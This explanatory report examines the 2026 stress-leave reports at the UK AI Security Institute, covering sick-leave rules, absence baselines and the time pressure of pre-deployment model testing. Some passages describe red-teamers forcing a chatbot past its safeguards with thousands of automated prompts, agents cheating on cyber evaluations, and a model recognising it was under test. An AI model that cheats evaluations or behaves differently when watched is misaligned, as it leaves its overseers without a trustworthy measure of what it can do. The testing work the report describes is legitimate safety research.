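# Stress leave among staff of the UK AI Security Institute, 2026

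## The AI Security Institute and what stress leave means in Britain

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, were on stress leave and receiving counselling. Everything below about that article comes from its reporter's public summary and other outlets' coverage, not from the article itself. That coverage includes *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), a South Korean newspaper piece by 이 (2026).

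### The Institute and its work

AISI mainly studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some of these are pre-deployment tests, in which staff look for dangerous abilities before the developer releases the model. They also look for weaknesses in its safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help. The Institute also has a red team, which deliberately attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

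According to its website, the AI Security Institute's staff also study how far models can assist cyber-attacks, how reliably they behave as intended, and how people could keep control of models that do not. They examine whether models can copy themselves or carry out AI research alone, and how AI could influence people's views. The Institute has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

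The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, traced the idea to a meeting that year at 10 Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who said that AI's abilities were accelerating. His account appears in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report that the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished. In November 2023 Sunak announced the new body, then named the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

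Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced the Institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that "security" better matched the Institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The initials stayed the same, and older documents about the "AI Safety Institute" concern the same organisation.

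### Its place in government in late 2026

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026), responsibility for the Institute was to move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

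Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that a new Number 10 unit would be in charge of AISI. This probably means the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which the government created in the same reorganisation to house Number 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, so the two accounts are compatible. The Institute's own website was out of date. Its footer still placed AISI within DSIT on the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the Institute's directors published at the end of November. The fact sheet is more reliable, and it is consistent with the fact that the Cabinet Office issued the AI minister's September statement to Parliament on the Institute's work.

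The stress report came two months after the government announced the move. Ball noted that reorganisations like this usually bring delay and confusion while staff find out who they now work for. One consultant who works closely with government had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Ball was describing Whitehall in general, though, and did not report on conditions inside AISI.

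### Money and staff

AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. The New York Times report gives a figure of £360 million in government money but does not specify a period. That would be about five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year, so it is most likely a total over several years. On 24 October 2026, a month after the stress report, the government promised the Institute an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify a period for this money either, so it cannot simply be added to the annual budget.

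A report from April 2026 put the Institute's total staff at about 250. The Institute's own figure of more than 100 covers only technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build and run the tests. Narayan (2026) also spoke of over a hundred technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given in October as minister for AI. The rest work in policy, operations and strategy. The New York Times counted "roughly 100 employees" in May, which contradicts the total of 250 unless the newspaper meant only technical staff. The choice of figure affects how large the absences appear, since a hypothetical five people on leave would be 2 per cent of the whole staff but up to 5 per cent of the technical staff.

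Many of the technical staff came from AI companies or universities, and some took large pay cuts. The New York Times reported that the highest salary below senior leadership was £145,000 and that many staff had turned down industry packages worth millions of dollars for what some called a government "tour of duty".

### Testing by agreement

AISI is not a regulator. It cannot license a model, fine a developer or forbid a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it also has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

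*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached the same view in November. The committee praised the Institute's work but warned about the limits of relying on companies' consent. A developer can withhold a new model from the government's testers until after its release or keep quiet about an incident, and it need not act when the testers judge a model less safe than the company does. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers over access as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

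Developers have often agreed to let the Institute test their models. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to the New York Times. Accounts differ on how much companies disclose beyond the model. The Institute says on its website that it has privileged access to developers' approaches to building their systems, but the New York Times reported that the Institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

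The government nonetheless expects much of this arrangement. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the September statement to Parliament, the minister tasked the Institute with building a scientific understanding of the most advanced systems, working with developers to strengthen them before release, and supplying independent evidence for government policy. A tester at AISI is therefore officially responsible for finding dangers, while the company decides whether to release the model.

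### How stress absence works, step by step

"Stress leave" is an everyday term for ordinary sickness absence in which stress is the stated reason. British employment practice has no separate category for it, and the same rules apply as for a broken leg or influenza.

An employee can self-certify for the first seven days of illness, without involving a doctor. They tell their employer that they are ill and, if asked, fill in a short form when they return. The seven days include weekends, so someone who falls ill on a Monday can be off for that whole week without medical evidence.

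From the eighth day of absence, the employer can ask for a fit note, which records whether an employee is fit for work. Family doctors write most fit notes, but nurses, occupational therapists, pharmacists and physiotherapists have also been able to write them since July 2022. The professional assesses the patient, in person or remotely, names the condition and marks the patient as either "not fit for work" or "may be fit for work". The second option comes with advice on changes that would make a return possible, such as shorter hours, different duties or a phased return. An employee who is signed off work has a "not fit for work" note for a stated period. During the first six months of an illness, a note can cover at most three months, and a longer absence requires another note. An employee who recovers early can go back before the note runs out.

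Civil servants get much more generous sick pay than the legal minimum. Since April 2026 employers have had to pay statutory sick pay from the first day of absence. The rate is £123.25 a week, or 80 per cent of average earnings where that is lower, for up to 28 weeks. Someone on the Institute's top salary of £145,000 earns about £2,790 a week, and the statutory rate alone would replace less than a twentieth of that.

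The usual terms for civil servants who joined since 2013 close most of that gap at first. In their first year of service, staff get one month on full pay and then one month on half pay. Each further year adds a month to both periods, up to five months each. Someone who joined the civil service when the Institute opened in November 2023 would have been in their third year in September 2026, entitled to three months on full pay and three on half. Longer-serving officials on older contracts can have more.

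These terms may not cover everyone who works at AISI. AISI notes on its careers page that the benefits it advertises are for full-time employees and may differ for people on consulting contracts or on secondment, meaning on loan from another organisation. A secondee's sick pay usually depends on the home employer, and a self-employed consultant may have none.

Employees can get support whether or not they are on leave. An employer can refer someone to occupational health, whose clinicians advise on fitness for work, a likely date of return and useful changes to the job. The employee has to consent before the clinicians send their report, which normally contains advice for the manager and leaves out the full medical history. Counselling is a separate service, and many people use it without taking any time off work. Many large employers pay an outside provider for a confidential telephone line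 and a limited number of sessions, and people can also seek therapy through the National Health Service.

### What being signed off establishes

When an employee is signed off, a health professional has judged them unfit for work for a period. This is firmer evidence than a complaint about pressure or a remark to a colleague.

"Stress" on a fit note is weak evidence about the patient's diagnosis. It may be the professional's full assessment, or a provisional description from a first appointment, when it is too early to tell whether the patient has depression. Professionals can also deliberately choose a broad term when a more exact one might harm the patient's wellbeing or position with their employer. Severity is just as hard for outsiders to judge, because being signed off can mean two weeks of rest or three months of incapacity.

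The evidence about cause is weaker still. The form has no field for assigning responsibility. A doctor may write "work-related stress", but that normally rests on the patient's account, since the doctor has not inspected the workplace or heard from the manager. The doctor also assesses fitness for work in general and does not examine the particular job. Trouble at home, bereavement or an earlier illness can combine with pressure at work, and a one-line entry will not show which of these contributed. The patient's account may be entirely right, but confirming it takes other evidence, such as independent accounts of the same conditions from several colleagues.

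### Stress, burnout, anxiety and depression

The official definitions distinguish between these words, which news reports often treat as interchangeable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator of workplace safety in Great Britain, defines stress as "the adverse reaction people have to excessive pressures or other types of demand". Work-related stress is such a reaction to demands at work. The HSE does not consider stress an illness, but says it can make people ill if it is severe or prolonged. The definition excludes pressure that does no harm, such as a deadline that an employee has enough time and help to meet.

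Burnout is a narrower term, which the World Health Organization (WHO) describes in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its three components are exhaustion, growing mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a sense of being ineffective at work. The description includes all three, so tiredness after a hard month does not qualify. The WHO applies the term only to working life and classes burnout as an "occupational phenomenon", not a medical condition. A British doctor can still sign off a patient who is too exhausted to work, whatever the problem is called.

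Anxiety disorders and depression, by contrast, are medical diagnoses, and neither requires a cause at work. The WHO's classification defines a depressive episode as low mood or loss of interest for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, with other symptoms such as poor concentration, disturbed sleep or feelings of worthlessness. Generalised anxiety disorder involves marked worry or apprehension on more days than not for at least several months, severe enough to cause real distress or interfere with ordinary life.

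The conditions can all involve poor sleep, irritability and trouble concentrating. The HSE notes that stress at work can aggravate an existing mental health problem or help to bring one on, but that people can also have work-related stress without anxiety or depression, and vice versa. A lighter workload may be enough to end a stress reaction, whereas depression can outlast the pressure that set it off and may need separate treatment.

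## What the Financial Times reported and how much it can show

Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia wrote the Financial Times article, which covered strain across the AI field, including at the companies that build the models. The claims about AISI were one part of the article.

### The claims and their sources

The central claim, as Fisher summarised it publicly, is that multiple AISI staff were signed off work with stress and in counselling. Fisher also reported low morale and burnout at the Institute, and attributed them to the tight schedule for testing new models and to staff alarm at AI's growing abilities and rapid rollout.

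Fisher attributed the account of low morale and its causes to four people with knowledge of the matter. Newspapers use this phrase for sources whom the reporters know but do not name. It could cover a person on leave, a close colleague, a manager or an official elsewhere in government who has heard about the problem. It is less clear who told the reporters about the absences. It may have been the same four people or someone else.

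"Burnout" here is probably the everyday word. Nothing in the available accounts suggests that a clinician assessed AISI's staff against the WHO's description.

이's account appeared four days after the article, with the same number of sources and the same two causes. But 이 described the absences differently, writing that several employees had taken leave because of psychological difficulties *or* had received professional counselling, so some of them may never have missed a day's work. Fisher's version deserves more weight because Fisher co-wrote the article and 이 was condensing it in another language. Even Fisher's version could describe a group in which some people were on leave and others were only seeing a counsellor.

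이 also wrote that the technology was spreading faster than expected, which is not in Fisher's summary. The headline is less reliable than the text below it, because it is about AI developers taking sick leave and resigning one after another, whereas AISI's staff test models that other organisations develop. Both writers were describing the same article, so agreement between their accounts does not corroborate what the article's sources said.

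People who had read the full article said that its sources included former staff and that the researchers who work on cyber-attacks and biology were especially alarmed. The researchers' alarm does not show that the people on leave worked in those teams.

### What the accounts leave out

None of these accounts gives the number of people on leave. "Multiple" can mean as few as two, and "several" usually means at least three, but neither word sets an upper limit.

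The dates of the absences are also missing, and they matter almost as much as the number. Five people being away in the same week would be noticeable in an organisation of about 250, and much more remarkable than five people each taking a fortnight off at different times in a year. Without dates, it is also impossible to match the absences to a particular round of testing or to the reorganisation of government in July.

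The accounts do not say which teams the absent staff belonged to, how long they were away or what their fit notes said. The word "stress" may have come from colleagues rather than a fit note.

The reporters had good reason to leave out such details, even if they knew them, because in a small organisation a team name and a date could be enough for colleagues to work out who was on leave. The omissions still limit what an outsider can conclude.

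### The search for confirmation

A search in early December 2026 found no later confirmation or denial of the absences, no parliamentary answer about them and no official absence figures for the Institute. This is weak evidence for or against the report's accuracy, because employers seldom discuss their staff's health in public.

The closest parliamentary answer predates the report. In November 2025 an MP asked how many staff at DSIT, then AISI's parent department, had been on mental health leave for six months or more, and why. Ian Murray, a minister in the department, replied on 3 December without giving a number, and only directed the MP to the government's published absence statistics (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025).

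Those statistics would not have answered the question. They mainly count working days lost, and their category for long absences starts at 29 calendar days, so it includes both six-week and six-month absences. They also aren't broken down below department level. DSIT's figure in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service sickness absence, 2025* (2025) included the Met Office, the Intellectual Property Office and the UK Space Agency, so a few long absences at AISI would be hard to detect in it.

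The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service sickness absence, 2026* (2026) also covers too early a period. It came out on 26 November, two months after the Financial Times article, but its figures are for the year to 31 March 2026. Absences in September 2026 belong to the following year's figures. If the government keeps to its recent timetable, it will publish those in late 2027, again as totals for whole departments.

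### How common stress absence is

Stress is a common reason for absence in Britain, so a few cases among 250 people may not be unusual. In November, the HSE published its estimate that 891,000 workers had stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by work in 2025/26, down from 964,000 a year earlier (Ingham, 2026, *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*). These conditions accounted for about half of all work-related illness and for 18.2 million lost working days.

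The number of days lost was higher in 2024/25, at 22.1 million, according to HRreview's *Revealed*. It fell by nearly a fifth in one year, so any calculation from these figures is best treated as approximate.

Civil servants lose more time to mental ill-health than these national figures might suggest. The Cabinet Office reported that they lost an average of 8.2 working days each to sickness in the year to March 2025, of which 2.9 days, or about 35 per cent, were for mental ill-health. Across the UK workforce, mental health conditions made up only 8.9 per cent of absences in 2025, according to Health & Protection's *Sickness absence far above pre-pandemic level at 150 million days*.

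Much of that contrast comes from the unit of measurement. The national figure is a share of occurrences of absence, so a day off with a cold counts as much as three months with depression, while the civil service figure is a share of days lost. Mental ill-health caused 47.1 per cent of the civil service's long-term absence (more than four weeks) and 16.7 per cent of its short-term absence. Given the average days lost in each category, roughly four-fifths of the days lost to mental ill-health came from long-term absences.

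AISI's staff are probably absent less than the average civil servant. DSIT lost 5.3 days per staff year, compared with 8.2 across the civil service. London, where AISI is based, had the lowest rate of any UK region. Absence also falls steeply with seniority, from 11.5 days in the most junior grades to 2.7 in the senior civil service, and AISI employs many highly paid specialists.

### A worked example for 250 staff

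Dividing the HSE's 891,000 cases by the number of workers gives a rate. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, estimated that workers lost 148.8 million working days to sickness and injury in 2025, or 4.4 days per worker. That implies about 33.8 million workers.

891,000 ÷ 33.8 million ≈ 2.6 per cent

2.6 per cent × 250 ≈ 6.6 people

An average British workforce of 250 would therefore include six or seven people with work-related stress, depression or anxiety over a year. At the same rate, the 100 or so technical staff alone would include two or three. The ONS figure covers the whole UK and the HSE's only Great Britain, but leaving out Northern Ireland's workers would raise these estimates only slightly.

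On this count, "several" is about what one would expect. HRreview noted that only 409,000 of the 964,000 cases in 2024/25 were new that year. At the same proportion, about three of the six or seven expected cases would be people who had recently become ill.

The sector figure Ingham cited is not a good reason to use a higher rate for a government body. It comes from an analysis by the law firm Specters, in which public administration and defence had the highest rate of work-related ill health of any sector, at 5,280 cases per 100,000 workers. But the HSE's national total of 1.8 million cases among 33.8 million workers gives about 5,300 per 100,000. The highest sector rate cannot be below the national average, so the two figures must have been calculated on different bases. The sector rate also covers every kind of work-related illness, including back problems.

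### Why prevalence differs from being signed off

The comparison so far is between two different things. The HSE's figure is a prevalence, the number of people who had a condition at some point in a period. It is based on workers' own reports and includes conditions that work caused or made worse. Someone who felt anxious about work for a month and never saw a doctor can be counted.

Fisher's claim is only about people who were signed off. Many people with work-related stress keep working, and others take a few days off by self-certifying, so the six or seven expected cases are too high a benchmark for the number on leave.

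Working days lost give a better comparison. Ingham put the average at 20.4 days per person affected. Multiplying that by 891,000 people gives 18.2 million, the HSE's total for days lost, so the average must include people who took no time off. Across the whole workforce, the total is 0.54 days per worker a year, or about 135 days for 250 staff. The Cabinet Office assumes 225 working days in a full-time year, so on a typical day fewer than one person in 250 (135 / 225 = 0.6) would be away with work-related stress, depression or anxiety.

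The same method works for the civil service figures, though these cover mental ill-health from any cause, not just work. The table's estimate for DSIT assumes that mental ill-health made up the same share of absence there as in the rest of the civil service.

| Baseline | Days lost per worker a year | Expected number away on a typical day, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related stress, depression or anxiety, Great Britain, 2025/26 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
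| Mental ill-health from any cause, DSIT, year to March 2025 (estimate) | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Mental ill-health from any cause, whole civil service, year to March 2025 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The choice of baseline changes the conclusion. The chance of "several" people being away at once is about 2 per cent on the national baseline for work-related conditions, 35 per cent on the DSIT estimate and 62 per cent on the figure for the whole civil service. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare and independent events. They assume that "several" means at least three people away on the same day, and that one person's absence does not affect another's.

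The most suitable baseline is probably somewhere between the first two. The national figure for work-related conditions may be too narrow, because a fit note does not establish that work caused an illness. The civil service category is too broad, because it includes conditions such as schizophrenia as well as stress. Three or more people on stress leave at once would therefore be somewhat unusual for an organisation of AISI's size, but could easily happen by chance.

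Even the 2 per cent figure would not show that AISI had a special problem. If Britain's workforce were divided into groups of 250, there would be about 135,000 groups, and at 2 per cent some 3,000 of them would have such a cluster on any given day. Reporters hear about a cluster when somebody tells them, and they are more likely to write about it if the organisation is already in the news.

The true number may also be higher than Fisher's sources believed. They could report only the absences they knew about, and an employee can be off for weeks without colleagues learning the reason.

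### What the testimony adds

The calculations don't show why people became ill. Ten absences could have ten unrelated causes, and a team under severe pressure could go a year without anyone taking sick leave. Low morale also mostly doesn't show up in absence statistics, because most people with low morale still come to work. The four sources are better evidence on these points.

Outsiders can check some of the conditions the sources described. If testing schedules were tight, the dates on which companies supplied and released their models should be close together. If staff were alarmed by what AI could do, the Institute's published results should contain findings that could alarm an informed person. Neither check would prove that these pressures made anyone ill, but a failed check would count against the sources' explanation.

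Four people who agree are stronger evidence than one if each formed a view separately, but colleagues who discuss their work every day may all have adopted the same explanation. It is also unclear from the accounts whether any of the four was on leave, managed someone who was, or had seen medical information. A colleague can notice long hours and anxious conversations at work without knowing about an illness or a divorce at home.

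Former staff have less to fear from speaking to a newspaper than current staff, and they can compare the Institute with wherever they went next. But some may have left because they were unhappy, and they have first-hand knowledge only of their time there. If they had been gone for months, their account of morale in September 2026 would depend on what former colleagues told them.

Four people's accounts also cannot show how widespread the low morale was. Unhappy employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. An anonymous survey of all staff would be a much better measure.

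Neither Fisher nor 이 ranked the two causes. The difference matters in practice because strain from tight schedules should ease when there are fewer models to test or more people to test them, but alarm about AI itself could persist even when there is less work. It might even grow if testers have more time to study a dangerous model.

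## How testing an unreleased model creates time pressure

The people who spoke to the Financial Times named tight testing schedules as one cause of strain. Published documents show that AISI has had as little as three working days for a set of tests on a new model, though a short window creates pressure only if there is too much work to fit into it.

### Who sets the deadline

The developer chooses the release date. A pre-deployment test is most useful if it finishes before then, because the developer can still strengthen its safeguards or delay the release if the test finds a weakness. After release, other people may discover the same weakness before the developer has fixed it.

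Developers give AISI access voluntarily, so it can ask for more time but cannot postpone a launch. It may also get no time. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Developers have practical reasons to keep tests short. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that a long test ties up the company staff who oversee it and may delay the launch. The model may also change during the test, so testers who start four weeks before launch could be examining a different version from the one the public gets.

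AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 account of its methods, describes a possible way around this. Staff could start sooner by doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the final one. AISI had not settled how similar the proxy would have to be.

A legal right to test models would ease time pressure only if it included enough time for testing. The AI minister told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The minister also said AISI already had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A law that guaranteed access to those companies' models without setting a minimum testing period would therefore not change the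 schedule.

### Preparation and access

AISI's staff do much of the work before the developer grants access. They design the tests, decide how to score them and draft a report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers comment on the plan. The Institute calls this process preregistration, and it leaves staff less to do once they have access.

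Preregistration moves work earlier but doesn't remove it, so staff need time between tests to do it. They also use that time to run their tests on public models, which gives them results to compare a new model with. If one test closely follows another, this preparation probably suffers first.

Once the developer grants access, testers need more than the version the public will use. They ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because otherwise they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. They also want to be able to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

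The testers then connect the model to their software and, for agent tests, give it tools such as a web browser or a file system. This step is hard to shorten safely because a faulty connection can make a capable model look weak in every later test. Testers can save time by having fewer technical discussions with the developer, but they may then have to work out for themselves how to get the best results from the model.

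Secrecy makes it harder to bring in extra people. AISI gives access only to named staff who need to know, and uses code names for each main company and each pre-deployment exercise. A colleague covering for someone on leave may therefore need clearance for the exercise and a briefing before starting work.

### Automated evaluations

Automated tests usually come first because they cover many subjects quickly. In its 2024 account, AISI described three tiers of testing, which it was still piloting:

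| Tier | Main work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies with human participants | Up to several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier of tests triggers the next tier. The most alarming models therefore need the most work, and testers learn that a model needs more tests only after they have used part of the time available.

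Even the light tier produces thousands of answers to grade. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its chemistry and biology question sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions, and staff normally repeat each task ten times, so the two sets produce more than 5,600 answers per model. Another AI model grades the answers using marking guides written by specialists, and human experts' scores serve as a check on the grading.

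The easiest saving is to repeat each task fewer times, but this makes rare successes easier to miss. Suppose that a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. The chance that it fails every time is:

10 attempts: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

5 attempts: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

Testers can also save time and money by limiting the computing power a model may use on each task. But in July 2026 the Institute warned that such tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

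Some ways of shortening a test reduce accuracy less than others. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where the result is still uncertain.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers have not found the right way to use it. They try different instructions, settings and tools, and sometimes fine-tune the model, a process called elicitation. Elicitation is hard to plan in full because the best method for one model may not suit the next. For that reason, AISI leaves the final instructions and settings out of its preregistered plans.

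AISI found that improving the supporting software raised the best models' average success rate on a public set of software engineering problems by almost 40 per cent in late 2024. A tester who had skipped that step would have reported much weaker performance.

Elicitation is also one of the first things evaluators cut when time is short. Charnock and colleagues wrote that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build special software for the model or repeat failed tests. They can still use existing tests and basic attacks, which mostly find obvious problems.

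### Attacking the safeguards

Much of the red team's work depends on persistence. In the New York Times account that The Star republished in May 2026, four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for information it was supposed to withhold. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

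The six hours cover only finding one way through. The team then shares the problem with the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. Somebody then has to test the fix. AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, went through several rounds of this before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both bodies tested successive versions of the company's filters for detecting such attacks.

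Better safeguards also take longer to break. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, breaking the later model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort. This makes the red team's workload hard to predict. If the team stops after two days without success, it cannot tell whether a third day would have been enough.

The team can save time by trying fewer kinds of attack or covering fewer subjects. It has less room to cut repeat tests, because even in 2024 AISI's experts usually tested each scenario only once.

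### Checking and reporting

People have to check the automated scores, since an agent may fail because a tool broke or pass by cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026. Staff can check for both by reading the transcript, the record of what the agent did, which is long for long tasks. In one cyber exercise, AISI completed 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. Two of those days were a weekend, when automated runs could continue without staff, but the transcripts still needed checking afterwards.

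AISI has built software to help with this reading. But using AI to save time has its own risk. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively "under time pressure" to fix the systems that were testing it. The company warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Finally, the testers report to the developer. The draft already exists, so they mainly add the results and explain how much confidence they deserve. If they have cut tests, the report needs more caveats. For Opus 4.6, AISI told Anthropic that it had found no sabotage of safety research in its tests. It also said that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test, and that it had not examined other routes to harm.

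Testers can also decline to give a conclusion. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. The model's output often included statements that it was being tested, so Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial further experiments. These would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

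### Documented test windows

Developers and testers do not always disclose how long a test lasted. miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model, and checked only some of them by hand. The figure for AISI's work on Opus 4.6 matches Anthropic's system card. Charnock and colleagues also reported that AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. METR and SecureBio, which appear in the table, are independent testing organisations.

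| Model | Released | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About 2–3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
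| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of that. It received access to Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday, which left five working days at most.

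Three figures, all for Anthropic's models, are not enough to show that AISI's testing windows were getting shorter. The three days for Opus 4.6 applied to one group of tests, on whether the model would sabotage research, and other teams at the Institute may have had longer. The AISI figures also stop seven months before the Financial Times report, so they do not show how tight the schedule was in the summer of 2026.

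In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. At least one pre-deployment test therefore took place within a few weeks of the newspaper's report. This is the closest evidence from that period, but it does not include how long the test took, and none of these sources records how many hours the staff worked.

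### How the load grew

AISI studied more than 30 frontier models between November 2023 and December 2025, or a little over one a month. It has not published a total for 2026, but its posts, developers' documents and press reports name at least ten models it tested between February and September, from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra. That is a similar rate, and the true rate may be higher because some tests never become public.

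Both counts include more than pre-deployment tests. In 2026 AISI assessed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are open-weight models that anyone can download, and there is no launch deadline when testing a model after release. Anthropic also paused some outside cyber testing after July, which makes the pace of testing that summer harder to judge.

The Institute also grew, from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by 2026. On these figures, there were fewer models per tester, so the number of models alone does not explain why the schedule would have become more stressful.

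The increased work needed to test each model better explains the time pressure. Safeguards take longer to break, and agents can work on longer tasks, which need more computing power and produce more output for staff to read. AISI has also added tests, including one for research sabotage, which it did not list among its priorities in 2024.

Companies also do not coordinate their releases to suit the testers. In work published in April 2026, AISI tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for research sabotage. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI published a cyber evaluation of that model too. GPT-6 Astra and, according to Anthropic (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out in September.

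A rough calculation suggests that overlaps are common. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after that. Suppose three companies each release a major model every nine weeks, at unrelated times, and each test lasts two weeks. While testers are working on one company's model, each of the other two has a 2 in 9 chance of supplying a new one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40 per cent.

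Releases may come even faster. AISI's directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The prime minister read MPs part of their letter at the end of November 2026 (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

### An invented example: two of eight testers on leave

In this invented example, eight people have ten working days to test a model before release. They have planned 80 person-days of tests, which leaves no time in reserve.

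Two people then go on leave before the first day. The other six have 60 person-days between them, and the release date does not move. They can keep all the tests, in which case each person has to do a third more work:

80 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.33

To finish every planned test, staff would have to work ten hours a day instead of 7.5 for two weeks. They could instead keep normal hours and drop 20 person-days of tests, a quarter of the plan, or drop ten person-days and each do about a sixth more work than normal.

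If the two people leave halfway through, the team loses less staff time, but the daily pressure on those who remain is the same. They have 40 person-days of tests left and 30 person-days of staff time, so they must either each do a third more work for the remaining week or cut ten person-days of tests.

Suppose a second model arrives after five days, with its own ten-day window and another 80 person-days of tests. The two windows together cover 15 working days.

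| Staff and models | Tests planned (person-days) | Staff time (person-days) | Share completed in normal hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people, one model | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Six people, one model | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Eight people, two models | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| Six people, two models | 160 | 90 | 56% |

The second model reduces the share of tests the full team can finish by as much as losing two people did. If both happen, the remaining six would in practice have to cut tests, because finishing them all would require each person to do nearly 80 per cent more work than normal, or more than 13 hours a day for three weeks.

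A good manager can limit the damage by dropping the least informative tests first, and automated runs need little staff time once started. But the calculation also treats testers as interchangeable, which is unrealistic in a small group of specialists. If the two people on leave were the only biologists, the team might lose all its expert biology testing while the cyber tests went ahead as planned.

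## What the cyber and biology testers were finding

The other cause that the Financial Times's sources gave for low morale was alarm at AI's growing abilities and rapid rollout. Many of AISI's published results could alarm an informed person, especially those about cyber-attacks. Some of the most striking came out only after the newspaper's report, but testers know their results before the public does, so staff in September 2026 may have been worried about findings that AISI published later or not at all.

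### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI tracks cyber progress partly by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete without help. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Staff timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

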